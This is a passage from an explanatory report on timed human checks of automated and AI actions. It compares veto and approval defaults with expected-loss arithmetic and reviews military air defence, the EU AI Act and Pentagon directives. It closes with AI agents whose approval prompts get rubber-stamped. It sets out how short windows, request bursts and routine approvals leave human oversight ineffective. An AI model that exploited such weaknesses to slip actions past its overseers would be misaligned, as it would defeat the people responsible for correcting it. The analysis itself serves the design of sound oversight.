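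This takes a lot of testing. If operators stop about 68% of errors, the designer needs about 84 wrong recommendations to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, operators have to review 1,680 recommendations in total, which would take 14 hours with back-to-back 30-second windows. Fourteen operators could do this in an hour each, but the designer would need more trials if some operators were much better than others.

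Even a perfect score may not be reassuring enough for a disastrous error, such as firing on an airliner. If operators stopped all 60 such errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be almost 5%.

Testing several lengths is more useful than testing one. If operators stop no more errors with 60 seconds than with 30, the designer should improve the display or the training instead of lengthening the window.

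### When several requests arrive together

A window that is long enough for one recommendation may be far too short for three. If three arrive together, each with a 30-second countdown, the operator has only ten seconds for each. In the illustrative model, this reduces her chance of catching each error from 0.68 to 0.10.

Dividing the time equally is also a bad strategy. Suppose one of the three recommendations is wrong and the operator has no idea which. The table shows her chance of stopping it.

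| How she spends the 30 seconds | Chance of stopping the error |
|---|---|
| Ten seconds on each of the three | 10% |
| Fifteen seconds on each of two | 24% |
| All 30 seconds on one | 23% |

The operator does worst when she gives all three actions equal attention, because she finishes hardly any of the checks. She would do better still if the display showed which action would cause the most harm if wrong.

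If the actions can wait, the system could show one request at a time and start each countdown only when the operator opens the request. The designer would also have to limit how often requests arrive. Suppose they arrive at random times and the operator checks every one, taking 16.6 seconds on average. If a request arrived every 40 seconds on average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about seven seconds before she could start on it. With one every 20 seconds, the average wait would be 48 seconds, even though she would be idle for a sixth of the time. If requests expired 30 seconds after arriving, many would expire before she could open them.

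These limits are inferences. Cummings and Mitchell's participants attacked more wrong targets when events came in groups, but the experimenters did not vary how many veto requests were open at once.

A second operator should help if the two divide the requests. If both are responsible for the same request, each may rely on the other to check it. Cummings discusses research on this effect, called social loafing, and suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in each decision. She also suspects people may pass responsibility to the computer as if it were another member of the group, though she says this needs more research.

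Another option is to change how much the system does alone as the workload changes. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend forecasting busy periods and planning which tasks the automation will take over. They based their guidelines on published research and two expert workshops, and did not test them in an experiment. Switching between approval and a veto could also cause mode errors.

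### Which default costs less?

If the window has to be short, the designer can compare the defaults by their expected loss, weighting the harm from each kind of mistake by how often it happens. In an example with invented numbers, 5% of recommendations are wrong, failing to take a correct action does 10 units of harm, carrying out a wrong one does C units, and the operator has ten seconds. With a veto, she stops 10% of the wrong actions and 2% of the right ones. If her approval is required instead, she approves 40% of the wrong actions and 70% of the right ones, partly because any check she doesn't finish counts as a refusal.

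The expected loss per recommendation is then:

veto: 0.05 × 0.90 × C + 0.95 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.045C + 0.19

approval: 0.05 × 0.40 × C + 0.95 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.02C + 2.85

The two are equal when 0.025C = 2.66, so the break-even cost is about 106.

| Cost of a wrong action | Loss with a veto | Loss with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.09 | 3.25 |
| 106.4 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 500 | 22.69 | 12.85 |

With these numbers, approval is better only if a wrong action does more than about ten times as much harm as missing a correct one. The harm probably exceeds that ratio when a drone bombs the wrong building, but probably not when it photographs the wrong field.

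If only 1% of recommendations were wrong and everything else stayed the same, the break-even cost would rise from 106 to about 554. A more reliable system therefore makes a veto easier to justify, provided operators still catch the same share of its errors. They might catch a smaller share, because people may check less when a system is nearly always right.

Giving the operator more time can reduce losses more than changing the default. Suppose that with 30 seconds she lets through 32% of wrong actions under a veto and still stops 2% of right ones. Under approval, she approves 27% of wrong actions and 95% of right ones. If a wrong action causes a loss of 500, the average loss per recommendation is about 8.2 under the veto and 7.2 under approval. Compared with a ten-second veto, ten-second approval would save about 10 per recommendation, and a 30-second veto would save about 14.

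Ruff's two studies only partly support choosing a default this way, because their results were mixed and they did not measure the drawbacks a designer would have to weigh.

### When waiting could be fatal

The obvious objection to requiring approval, and to longer windows, is that an incoming missile leaves little time to respond. Expected loss can account for this if we assign a loss to letting a missile through. Suppose this is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and each mistake counts as a loss of 500. With the same ten-second success rates, the expected loss is 32 with a veto and 152.5 with approval. The veto is much better because under approval the operator fails to authorise 30% of the necessary interceptions.

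This argument supports a veto for incoming missiles, but not for everything an air-defence system might shoot at. A ballistic missile comes down far faster than an airliner can fly, so the system could fire by default at objects above a certain speed and wait for approval before firing at anything slower. This idea is attractive because both victims of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns were aircraft. The rule should use the measured speed rather than the computer's label, because the label may be wrong. The rule would not resolve the conflict for cruise missiles and drones, which can fly like ordinary aircraft.

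Operators can also make some decisions before an attack begins. For example, they could mark the corridors that friendly aircraft will use and forbid the system to fire there without approval. Neerincx and colleagues argue more generally that human control depends on when people decide and how long they have, as well as on who decides. They recommend preparing and rehearsing routines for urgent situations. Deciding in advance avoids some hurried checks, but it carries the risk that an enemy might fly down the same corridor.

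Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, another air-defence system. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human, and discuss harm under both. They conclude that training, doctrine and procedures can lead organisations to use similar technology in very different ways. However, they exclude time constraints from their study, so their comparison cannot show which approach is safer when an operator has ten seconds to decide.

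### Pauses, extensions and reversible first steps

When the window ends, a system can act, give up, or take a holding action that keeps the situation safe while someone decides. A drone could circle, for example, or a bank's software could leave a suspicious payment pending. Holding works only while the situation stays safe. A drone has limited fuel, and a delay at one target could make it late for the next.

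The operator could also have a button that extends the window. Suppose the button adds 20 seconds to a ten-second veto window, and she presses it whenever she is still checking. In the illustrative model, she would stop 68% of wrong actions instead of 10%, but would also delay 77% of the right ones. If each of those delays counted as a loss of 1 and a wrong action as a loss of 500, the expected loss would be 8.92, compared with 22.69 for the plain veto and 12.85 for approval. If a wrong action counted as a loss of only 20, the expected loss would be 1.24, slightly worse than the plain veto's 1.09.

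If an operator asks for more time on 77% of recommendations, the standard window is too short. Designers should log extensions and lengthen the standard window if operators routinely use them. The system still needs a final default for when the extension ends, since the operator may have left her desk.

Another approach is to take away the system's authority to act if the operator seems to have stopped paying attention. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar change to Tesla's driver-assistance software. In a December 2023 recall of two million cars, an update added more prominent alerts and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were attentive. A veto system could likewise switch to requiring the operator's approval after several windows in a row expire without a response. But an operator who has checked a correct recommendation also has no reason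 to respond, so the system would need another sign of attention, such as whether she had opened the evidence. It is also unclear how well Tesla's changes worked, and the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation in April 2024.

Unanswered requests can go to someone else. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 Pentagon memo requires officials who ask for permission to use counter-drone equipment to notify the defence secretary's office if they get no answer within 30 days. Silence therefore counts as neither approval nor refusal. A weapon operator with ten seconds to decide would not have time to pass the decision to a superior, but a bank or a software company often would.

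Requiring an explanation for only one answer can favour the other. Under the same memo, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, while ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals. If operators had to justify every veto in the same way, they might let doubtful actions go ahead to avoid the paperwork. The memo does not change the rules for operating counter-drone weapons, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The Pentagon issued a "corrected copy" in November, so some details may have changed (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

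Where possible, it may be best to begin with a step that people can undo. This lengthens the decision window without delaying the start. A program could move old files to a recovery folder for a week before deleting them. An air-defence crew could warn an aircraft by radio while the launcher gets ready to fire.

The evidence for reversible steps is indirect. A second chance may have helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, but the experimenters did not compare reversible with irreversible actions. Some first steps also carry risks; for example, a hostile pilot could learn from a radio warning that the crew has seen him.

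### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that affect people's safety or rights, such as software for screening job applicants. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

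It does not set a minimum time for any of this. A system with a ten-second veto has a stop button, but in the illustrative model the operator would stop only a tenth of its errors. Knowing about automation bias would not give the operator more time. A regulator could reasonably argue that such oversight is not effective.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This rule requires approval rather than allowing a veto, so nothing should happen if the two people don't answer. The rule also seems to conflict with Cummings's advice to involve as few people as possible. Requiring separate confirmations may reduce social loafing, but each person still knows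 that somebody else is checking.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not affect a weapon like the Patriot.

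### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much time that judgment requires.

The directive calls a weapon with something like a veto "operator-supervised". The operator must be able to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This gives the designer a deadline for intervention, which depends on the weapon and its target, but the definition does not ensure that the operator can finish a check by then. If an interceptor must launch within 10 seconds and the check takes 20, a working stop button might satisfy the definition even though the operator would have to decide whether to press it before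 finishing the check.

The directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement or request further instructions from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. This cautious expiry rule protects against a weapon that keeps searching for a target after circumstances have changed, but it does not help an operator who has ten seconds to stop an attack that is going as planned.

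The directive requires special approval from senior officials for many autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. This exemption reflects the missile-defence objection, since waiting for a person is most dangerous during such attacks, although that is also when the person has the least time to catch a mistake.

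The directive may change soon, or may have changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to June 5, which put the deadline at September 3, and notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision. The memorandum calls for controllable AI, defined as AI that can be monitored and corrected "as needed", but does not specify how much time a person should get to do this.

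The revision could at least make the vocabulary clearer. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written in July while the update was still pending, says that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The difference matters for time limits because a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, won't attack if she doesn't respond, whereas a supervised autonomous weapon may.

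Congress could add its own rules. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But as of November 17, Congress had still not finished its annual defence bill, which often includes such rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

International rules look less likely to require a human check. At a United Nations meeting in March, several countries pressed for binding language on human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In September, the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of a draft requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*,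 which relays a Washington Post report. As UNN describes it, the deleted requirement did not specify how long the person should have to verify a target.

### How people review AI-selected targets and AI-written code

Militaries already use AI to help choose targets, but little is public about how carefully people check its suggestions. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report that draws partly on the Washington Post, the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds.

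Many people could have worked at once, so each could have had more than 86 seconds to review a target. If each review took half an hour, 21 people working around the clock could have checked all 1,000. The report gives no review times and describes no veto that expired. Judging the quality of the review would require knowing how many people took part, what independent evidence they saw and how many suggestions they rejected.

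The Pentagon may not always collect that kind of information itself. In a review published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage and may not have had monitoring plans yet.

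None of these answers concerned a timed veto, but monitoring is especially important for timed vetoes because operators' habits may change over months of use. Without continued records of vetoes, late button presses and errors that went through, a designer would not know if a window that worked in testing had stopped working.

Pentagon guidance that took effect on September 8 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to any software function that is critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat all AI-generated code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as code that people write. MeriTalk mentions no deadline after which a change goes ahead without approval. The guidance sets rules for review and is not evidence of how well people carry it out.

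AI agents, which do tasks such as editing files and running programs, often ask for approval as they work. Even if the agent waits as long as it takes for an answer, the user may feel pressure to clear the prompts and get on with the job. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes a minute, the user would spend more than three hours a day checking. She might well start approving everything, as the operators in Dunlap's unmanned-aircraft study did with proposals that were usually right. She would have more time for each decision if the agent asked only about actions that are hard to undo and did the rest on a copy of the files.
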